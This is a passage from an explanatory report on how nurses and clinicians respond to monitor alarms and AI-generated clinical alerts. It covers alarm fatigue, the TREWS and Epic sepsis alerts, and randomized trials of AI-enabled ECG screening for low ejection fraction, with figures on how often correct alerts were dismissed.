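| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses generally responded more slowly after many needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The nurses also had little information to help them choose among alarms, because their phones showed only the room number and the word "monitor", not what was wrong.

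This is the cry-wolf pattern from the laboratory, but the study cannot show that needless alarms caused the delays. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A nurse busy with another patient will take longer to respond, and a loose sensor may keep setting off alarms until the nurse arrives. The nurse's absence would then explain both the alarms and the delay. A nurse may also respond slowly because they have just checked a child whose monitor alarms constantly and know that the child is stable.

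A larger study by the same group, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found that the average response time was over 10 minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster if they had previously dealt with an alarm that needed intervention. Such an alarm may restore some trust in the monitor, but it may also just show the nurse that the patient is seriously ill.

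The best causal evidence on message frequency comes from outside the hospital record, in a trial described by Ancker and colleagues that randomly varied how clinicians received public health messages. For each additional message per week, the odds that clinicians remembered a message's content fell by 41%. However, forgetting a message is different from overriding an accurate alert.

### Correct sepsis alerts

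Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Johns Hopkins developed TREWS, a system that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the health record. It alerts clinicians with an icon in the patient list rather than a pop-up that interrupts them. They can open the alert, see why it appeared, and record whether the patient has sepsis.

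According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts from 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years, and clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts. The researchers later applied fixed criteria to the records to identify which patients had sepsis. The second row of the table and the figures for patients without sepsis are calculated from the published counts.

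| TREWS alerts | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 |
| Evaluated by a clinician | About 7,600 | About 20,600 |
| Confirmed as sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Confirmed, as a share of those evaluated | 71% | About 25% |

Clinicians therefore dismissed 29% of the correct alerts they evaluated. Many of these patients' doctors may have suspected sepsis before the alert, so this rate is comparable to the overall dismissal rates in imaging. Clinicians also dismissed 29% of alerts (712 of 2,463) for patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared and whose clinicians responded within three hours. This second rate is more comparable to the dismissal rate for findings that readers missed unaided, though a doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering antibiotics. It is far below the roughly 70% for early CAD.

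Several features of TREWS could explain the difference. About one alert in four was for a patient with sepsis, and clinicians could examine the patient and order blood tests instead of looking at the same image again. At clinicians' request, the developers had also made TREWS alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared, which makes an alert easier to believe but gives less warning.

The 29% covers only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert, so it leaves out some of the worst possible dismissals, those followed by a longer delay or no antibiotics at all. Among sepsis patients, the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms, was younger, or was severely ill in other ways, and during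 evening and night shifts. Clinicians who had recently used the system dismissed them less often.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours. The clinicians' responses were not randomized, and patients with obvious sepsis may get both a faster response and better treatment for other reasons. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers are entitled to revenue from the system.

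Clinicians responded very differently to a sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of health records. The same review gives it a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That figure does not show how many correct alerts they ignored. The commentary also reports that the model's success rate in one evaluation fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Some of its correct alerts may therefore have reflected suspicions that doctors already had.

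*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomized trial in Thailand that gives firmer evidence that sepsis alerts can change care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the control group.

### Electrocardiogram alerts

Some AI software can detect signs in an ECG that the heart is pumping weakly, which a doctor reading the same trace would usually not see. Doctors measure pumping by the ejection fraction, the share of blood that leaves the heart's main chamber with each beat. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can confirm whether it is low. Unlike a radiologist looking at a prompt, a clinician who receives an ECG alert can check it with a much better test.

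The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested an AI that uses electrocardiograms to identify patients with low ejection fraction. It randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to see the AI's results or to provide usual care. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure, and the AI flagged about 6% of each group.

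| Patients flagged by the AI | Clinicians saw the result | Clinicians did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction within 90 days | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The alerts led to more diagnoses, but about half of the flagged patients had no scan. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that 343 were scanned and 349 were not. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email for each positive result and further emails if they neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason, so they had not simply overlooked a message.

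Without the alerts, 61.9% of flagged patients would have gone unscanned. The alerts reduced this by 11.5 percentage points, so they changed the decision for only about one in five of the patients who would have gone unscanned.

The extra scans were worth doing. The alerts led to additional scans in 11.5% of flagged patients and additional diagnoses in 5.0%, which suggests that about 43% of the additional scans found a low ejection fraction, no lower than the yield of about 38% for scans clinicians ordered without the alerts. This estimate is imprecise, but it describes the borderline patients, whereas the Stockholm mammography trial could not separate such patients from the average. It suggests that ordering more scans would have found more disease.

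The number of correct alerts that clinicians did not act on depends on how many of the 349 unscanned patients had a low ejection fraction, so the table gives results under three assumptions. In the table, 135 patients were diagnosed with the alerts available, and about 100 would have been diagnosed without them.

| Unscanned patients with low ejection fraction | Correct alerts not acted on | Share of all correct alerts | Share of correct alerts on patients who would otherwise have gone undiagnosed |
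|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 21% | 50% |
| 20% | 70 | 34% | 67% |
| 40% | 140 | 51% | 80% |

Thao and colleagues assumed in their cost model that 34% of the unscanned patients had a low ejection fraction. They based this figure on earlier tests of the software and a stricter definition of low ejection fraction. If it is roughly right, primary care clinicians failed to act on correct alerts about as often as mammogram readers dismissed correct early CAD prompts on cancers they had missed. But some patients may have declined scans, and clinics may have postponed other scans when the pandemic began in early 2020.

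Clinicians in the trial differed widely in how often they followed the alerts. Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022) examined this variation in a further analysis, *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* reports that the clinicians who followed the alerts most were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them least. The high adopters tended to have less experience with complex patients, but did not differ significantly in age or years in practice. Mayo Clinic holds a patent on the software.

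A later trial in Taiwan tested similar alerts on 13,631 inpatients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports new diagnoses in 13.0% of high-risk patients whose doctors received the AI result and 8.9% of those whose doctors did not. Doctors who received the result ordered about as many echocardiograms overall as those who did not, but they referred more high-risk patients to a cardiologist, according to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026). Counting only echocardiograms would therefore have missed part of the doctors' response to the alerts.

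*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026) combined these two trials with one among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Patients whose clinicians had the AI result were 36% more likely to receive a new diagnosis, with a plausible range of 12% to 64%. Neither the American nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to test whether earlier diagnosis kept patients out of hospital or helped them live longer.
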